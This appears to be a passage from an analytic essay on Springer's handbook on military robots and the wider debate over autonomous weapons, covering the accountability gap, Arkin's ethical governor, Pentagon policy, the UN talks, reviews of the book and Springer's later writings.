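Suppose an army sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy tanks in a valley. Families are fleeing the fighting on a line of tractors, which the software classifies as armored vehicles, and the aircraft kills thirty people. The programmer can say that the software passed its tests, that she had told the army it would sometimes make mistakes, and that nobody foresaw tractors in a column. The commander can say that he ordered a lawful attack with an approved weapon and never chose those targets. The manufacturer can say that it built what the government specified, a defense that American courts recognize for military contractors. Each of them may be telling the truth, and the resulting difficulty of holding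 anyone responsible is called the accountability gap.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. In his view, the more a weapon makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame its programmer or commander for them, and blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can really punish it. He therefore thought it wrong to use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

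Trsek answered that responsibility moves up the chain of command. Before a mission, a commander could set how closely an object must match a stored image of a tank before the weapon may fire. A stricter setting would let more tanks escape but put fewer tractors in danger. Whoever chose the setting would be responsible for the risk, which Trsek defined as the probability of a wrong identification multiplied by its consequences.

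This works well if the commander in the valley chose a loose setting, but less well in the case Sparrow had in mind, where the commander chose a strict setting and the software failed in a way nobody had predicted. The two men were partly discussing different weapons. Trsek wanted machines that follow fixed rules against tanks and aircraft, while Sparrow was thinking of machines whose behavior their makers could not foresee.

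Human decisions can also leave a gap in accountability. Trsek discussed a 1994 incident over northern Iraq in which two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. The crew of an American radar plane knew about the helicopters but had not told the pilots. A court-martial later acquitted the only officer it tried. Even so, investigators could ask each person what he had seen and why he had acted, and judge whether the answers were reasonable.

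Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It feels no fear or anger and will not avenge a dead friend. Arkin proposed software called an "ethical governor", which would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them. He expected robots to break these rules sometimes, but less often than people do. A research team at California Polytechnic State University, whose work Grant quotes, added that such robots could report soldiers' crimes to their commanders.

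Critics doubted that anyone could turn the laws of war into software. Heyns raised the question in his 2013 report on these weapons, which the ban campaign summarizes on its page *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Recognizing a tank is a fairly narrow task, but it takes some knowledge of people and places to recognize that a man is surrendering, or is carrying a rifle only to guard his sheep. Trsek conceded in 2014 that existing machines might not tell a terrorist in city clothes from "a civilian in his pajamas". Better software may answer that objection, and soldiers make such mistakes too. Villagers told Alston in 2008 that foreign forces in Afghanistan had attacked men irrigating their fields at night.

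Proportionality is a harder problem for Arkin because there is no agreed scale for weighing civilian lives against military gain, so a programmer would have to pick one in advance. Soldiers' emotions can also do good as well as harm, since pity sometimes stops a person from carrying out an order that a machine would follow.

Arkin and Sparrow can both be right, because a weapon might kill fewer civilians than soldiers would and still leave nobody accountable for those it did kill. Readers who care most about the number of deaths will lean toward Arkin, and those who think victims are owed an explanation from a responsible person will lean toward Sparrow.

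### From November 2012 to the UN talks

Springer could have drawn on Sparrow and Arkin, but not on Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*. Human Rights Watch argued there that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the tests of distinction and proportionality and would leave an accountability gap, and it wanted a treaty to ban their development, production and use. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman published a critique on 26 November 2012, a week after the report came out. They later wrote a paper on "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can", according to *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, CNAS's bibliography of the debate.

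The Pentagon's directive of 21 November took neither side completely. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not define "appropriate". Guns like the Phalanx could keep defending ships and bases under human supervision. Most weapons with greater autonomy needed senior officials' approval before development and again before use. Grant took the directive as permission to go "full speed ahead", though she noted its added restrictions on aiming such weapons at people. The Pentagon's January 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment and the senior review, and neither version banned autonomous weapons.

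Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a UN convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement that more than a hundred other countries want. Their latest mandate was to draft the elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

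## How was it reviewed and taught, and where did Springer go next?

Most reviewers of the handbook were advising libraries on what to buy. Slack wrote the fullest review, in *Reference and User Services Quarterly*, a journal of the American Library Association, and called the book "versatile and balanced". She thought Springer explains the advantages of military robots fully while consistently addressing the ethical problem of letting them kill. He also traces how thinking about the ethics of robots developed, though the book has no separate heading for this subject.

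Slack worked at Vincennes University, which has large programs in advanced manufacturing and owned many general books on robotics. She recommended the handbook to academic libraries that serve students of robotics, manufacturing, homeland security and law enforcement, and thought it would also suit courses in computer science, ethics and artificial intelligence. She expected many public libraries to want it too, because the public had become interested in drones. She did not mention international law or political science, although much of the debate about drone strikes was taking place in those fields.

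Her praise for Springer's fairness is limited evidence of it. She does not describe any argument he presents on either side, or mention that his documents include nothing by a critic of the strikes. A librarian choosing books mainly needs to know whether they cover the topic for students, and has less reason to check how well the author handles each side.

Four other reviews are easiest to find as short extracts, which the publisher chose to promote the book and the Portobello Bookshop reprints. *Choice*, which reviews books for college libraries, called the handbook a "good introduction" that provides a basic overview. *Reference Reviews* also thought it a useful introduction, and a guide to current literature. *Booklist* recommended it to readers from high school up, especially for information on what current machines could do. *ARBA*, an annual guide to reference books, welcomed it because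 "available sources are scarce". The publisher would have left out any complaints in the full reviews, but three of the four extracts describe the book as a starting point, which is what Springer and his publisher intended.

Library Journal's review of *Cyber Warfare*, Springer's next book in the same series, warned that such books can quickly become outdated, a problem the extracts leave out. The review expected *Cyber Warfare* to stay useful for some years because it concentrated on history instead of specific technology. The robot handbook was more likely to become outdated because it profiles eighteen machines. *Cyber Warfare* also included the views of five other researchers, which would have been a simple way to bring critics into the earlier book.

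### Who used it?

Libraries bought the handbook. The Greenville library catalogue in South Carolina lists a copy on the shelf at each of three branches, though it doesn't show whether anyone has read them.

Published syllabuses that assign the book are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that the book was neglected, since schoolteachers rarely put their reading lists online and students can use a reference book without being assigned it.

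One relevant surviving syllabus is *The Drone Revolutions* (Keenan, Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2016), for a 2016 undergraduate seminar at Bard College in New York State. Its core text was Singer's *Wired for War*, from which it assigned eight chapters. Most of the other readings were documents, including a CIA study of targeted killing and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Springer's handbook is not on the list. The teachers could link to newer documents than the ones Springer reprints, and Singer's book contained predictions the class could test. For the final assignment, each student took two machines or technologies from Singer's book and found out what had become of them. Holland Michel and Gettinger based their survey of thirty machines on the students' research.

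The clearest record of someone using the handbook is the monograph by McCafferty, an Army major. He divided writing about military robots into technical and philosophical works and put Springer's book among the technical ones, and he cited it for history. His sources on ethics were Arkin, Sparrow and M. Shane Riza, who feared that robots would make people almost nonchalant about war. His sources on law were Singer and Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame. McCafferty is only one reader, but he evidently did not see the handbook as a book about drone ethics.

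### Cannon, fortresses and robots

McCafferty had found no thesis in the handbook, but Springer presented one in April 2014, fifteen months after the book came out, at a weekend of talks for history teachers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia held the event with a military museum and a college. The slides for his talk, *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs*, begin with the claim that robots and cyber war are a revolution in military affairs, by which he meant a change in technology, doctrine or strategy that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. He argued that the United States, as the leader in both fields, had a chance to shape this revolution and prevent some of its harm. He also told the teachers that robots would change how governments decide whether to go to war.

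His historical example was the length of sieges:

| Period | Siege | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Before effective siege guns** | Calais, 1346–47 | 12 months |
| | Cherbourg, 1418 | 7 months |
| | Rouen, 1418–19 | 6 months |
| **After better gunpowder artillery** | Harfleur, 1449 | 17 days |
| | Bayeux, 1450 | 16 days |
| | Blaye, 1451 | 5 days |
| **After new fortresses** | Haarlem, 1572–73 | 7 months |
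| | Leiden, 1573–74 | 12 months |
| | Breda, 1624 | 9 months |

High stone walls could keep an army out for months until cannon became powerful enough to knock them down. Engineers then designed the *trace italienne*, a fortress whose low, thick walls absorbed cannonballs and whose projecting bastions let defenders fire along the walls. In Springer's table, the average length of a siege falls from about eight months to less than two weeks, then rises above nine months.

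Nine sieges are a small sample, and guns were not the only reason some were short. By 1450 the English were losing their French territories and could seldom send an army to relieve a besieged town. But the example supports Springer's warning that being first is "not always a lasting advantage". It is less clear how far the example applies to robots. Fortresses countered cannon directly, while jamming, perhaps the closest equivalent for drones, only encourages armed forces to build drones with more autonomy.

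FPRI made Springer a senior fellow that June and said he was researching books on military robotics and cyber warfare. He returned to the theme in a 2016 lecture recorded by C-SPAN, the American public-affairs channel. According to FPRI's *Revolutions in Military Affairs* (2016), he moved from Napoleon, Grant and Eisenhower to how quickly Bush and Obama had adopted drones and cyber weapons.

### War without casualties

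Springer developed the thesis into a book, *Outsourcing War to Machines*, which Praeger published in February 2018. Its first two chapters are about revolutions. Two later chapters, "Robot lawyers" and "Morality for machines?", cover law and ethics, which are much less prominent in the handbook's headings. According to the publisher's description, Springer argues for limits on developing military robots "before it is too late".

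He wrote that supporters and opponents of these machines were both right. Robots let a country fight without risking its own troops, which removes one of the main restraints on leaders starting wars. Before bombing Libya in 1986, Ronald Reagan and his advisers spent weeks discussing a single night of airstrikes because they knew the pilots might die. The three presidents from George W. Bush to Donald Trump could order an attack on one person almost anywhere without risking a pilot's life.

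Springer took the argument further in *AI on the Battlefield?* (Springer and Whitt, 2020), a February 2020 podcast for War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. He told Jacqueline Whitt, a professor of strategy, that the political consequences of risking robots were "almost nil", since no family grieves for a robot. A president who sends troops into danger must notify Congress under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, but might not have to if only machines go. The Obama administration had already made a similar argument in 2011, when Koh told the Senate that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution, partly because it put few Americans at risk.

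The comparison with Reagan makes drones look more novel than they were. In 1998 Bill Clinton attacked targets in Afghanistan and Sudan with cruise missiles, which put no pilots in danger either. But a cruise missile flies once, toward a target that somebody has already found, while a Predator can watch a house all day and strike when a particular man comes out. This gives a president many more opportunities to attack.

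McCafferty reviewed research on public opinion and cites Eric Larson of RAND, who found that Americans' tolerance for casualties depends mainly on the expected benefits and chances of success. He also cites Hugh Smith, who concluded that the public becomes less tolerant of casualties the further a war is from the nation's core interests. Springer likewise thought Americans would accept heavy losses for a goal they believed in. If so, robots would have little effect on a decision like entering the Second World War, but a much greater effect on decisions about small, distant campaigns that voters care little about, such as the one in Yemen.

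The war in Ukraine shows that plentiful drones do not prevent heavy casualties once a war has started. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and notes President Zelenskyy's aim of producing a million in 2024. Soldiers still died in large numbers. This does little to refute Springer, whose claim was about the decision to attack. Ukraine was defending itself, and Russia had invaded with a large conventional army.

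Springer did not expect wars between machines to stay bloodless. He thought a country whose robots had lost would keep fighting until its people had suffered terribly, so the winner might turn its machines on them, and the result could be genocide. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, similarly told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that people would probably still have to suffer and die for wars to end. This is hard to reconcile with Springer's claim that robots are changing the nature of war as well as the way armies fight, because if only human suffering makes a country surrender, the most important part of war has stayed the same.

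### Autonomous, lethal and offensive

Springer most feared weapons that are autonomous, lethal and offensive. He called this combination the "dark triad" and said he was comfortable with any two of the three. The Global Hawk is unarmed, and the Predator cannot fire by itself. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defense system, can choose its targets and shoot, but only defensively. It calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those that will miss populated areas.

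Springer said engineers had come close in the 1990s with LOCAAS, an experimental American weapon that searched for Soviet-designed tanks. As he described it, it fired several rounds and then used its own body as the last one. It kept hitting the same tanks because it could not track which ones it had already hit. He thought modern computing would solve this. A hundred simple robots could now map a city the size of Chicago in about a week by following three rules: keep moving and report what you see, stay away from the other robots, and back out if you get stuck.

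He told Whitt, "We have designed but not fielded those systems." That was doubtful even in 2020. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists weapons like the Harpy among those that countries have fielded for decades and that can select and attack targets without a human under certain conditions. The Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Springer may have meant only the United States, but he had written in 2018 that no country had fielded such a weapon except for defense. He could reply that homing on a radar signal is hardly a choice, but he called LOCAAS fully autonomous even though it also searched for one narrow class of target.

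Springer wanted a person to decide mainly because nobody can punish a machine, and he doubted that a commander could answer for a robot in the same way as for a soldier. To show how hard accountability already is, he recalled the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, where American troops killed some 400 civilians and Lieutenant William Calley spent only a few years under house arrest. The example partly weakens his argument, because it shows that a government may not punish people even when it can.

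Springer also described a South African anti-aircraft gun that turned on a stand full of officers because it mistook the fan in a portable toilet for a target. He seems to have combined two events. A gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise in 2007, but the spectators and the toilet fan come from stories about the Sergeant York, an American gun of the 1980s. The 2007 deaths are still a serious warning about automated guns, but not about software mistaking a fan for an aircraft.

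The argument from punishment also does not explain why Springer accepted defensive weapons, which can kill the wrong people and cannot be punished for it either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. A better reason for the distinction is that a defensive weapon usually guards a known place against fast objects, often with no time for a person to decide. A machine sent out to hunt for targets will encounter many more kinds of people and vehicles, and its commander can usually wait.

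### Are limits practical?

Springer told Whitt that the existing legal and ethical framework was inadequate because the machines were too new. McCafferty cites O'Connell's opposite view that drones have "not created a revolution in legal affairs". But O'Connell was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, so her point does not settle the question for autonomous weapons.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argued more directly against new restrictions. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula (2024) opposed a ban and what he saw as excessive international regulation. The UN General Assembly had called for "appropriate rules and measures", and in the Mitchell Institute (2024) version of the essay, he replied that the Pentagon's directive already supplied them. The directive sets duties for offices and commands throughout the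 department. This partly answers Springer, since an investigator could at least question the officials who approved a weapon, but the directive binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it.

Competition is a stronger reason to doubt that limits will hold. SCSP (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the Pentagon must act urgently because China and Russia are committed to developing autonomous weapons. If, as Springer's theory holds, countries that adopt a military revolution early gain a decisive advantage over others, the United States would take a serious risk by holding back alone.

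Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras (2024) went further in *Beyond Belief*, which appeared in the same journal that had carried an interview with Springer. They wrote that moral objections have a "dismal record" of preventing terrible weapons and should not hold back military AI that makes lethal decisions. They thought governments do better at controlling a weapon's use after it has spread, especially when both sides have it. In at least one case, though, governments acted earlier, agreeing in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had brought them into general use. But those lasers were much easier to give up than robots, which Springer thought too useful for any country to abandon.

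Springer's test would allow most of the machines in the handbook, so it fell short of abolition. The limit would still be difficult to enforce, because an aircraft that needs a person's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the requirement. Springer called himself "100% a pessimist" and imagined a president with an army of machines that would carry out any order, constitutional or not.

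Springer appears to have made no prominent statement about military robots in 2025 or 2026, though his Foreign Policy Research Institute profile still lists drone warfare among his research areas. His biography at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, lists *Outsourcing War to Machines* as one of his two most prominent works and does not mention the handbook.
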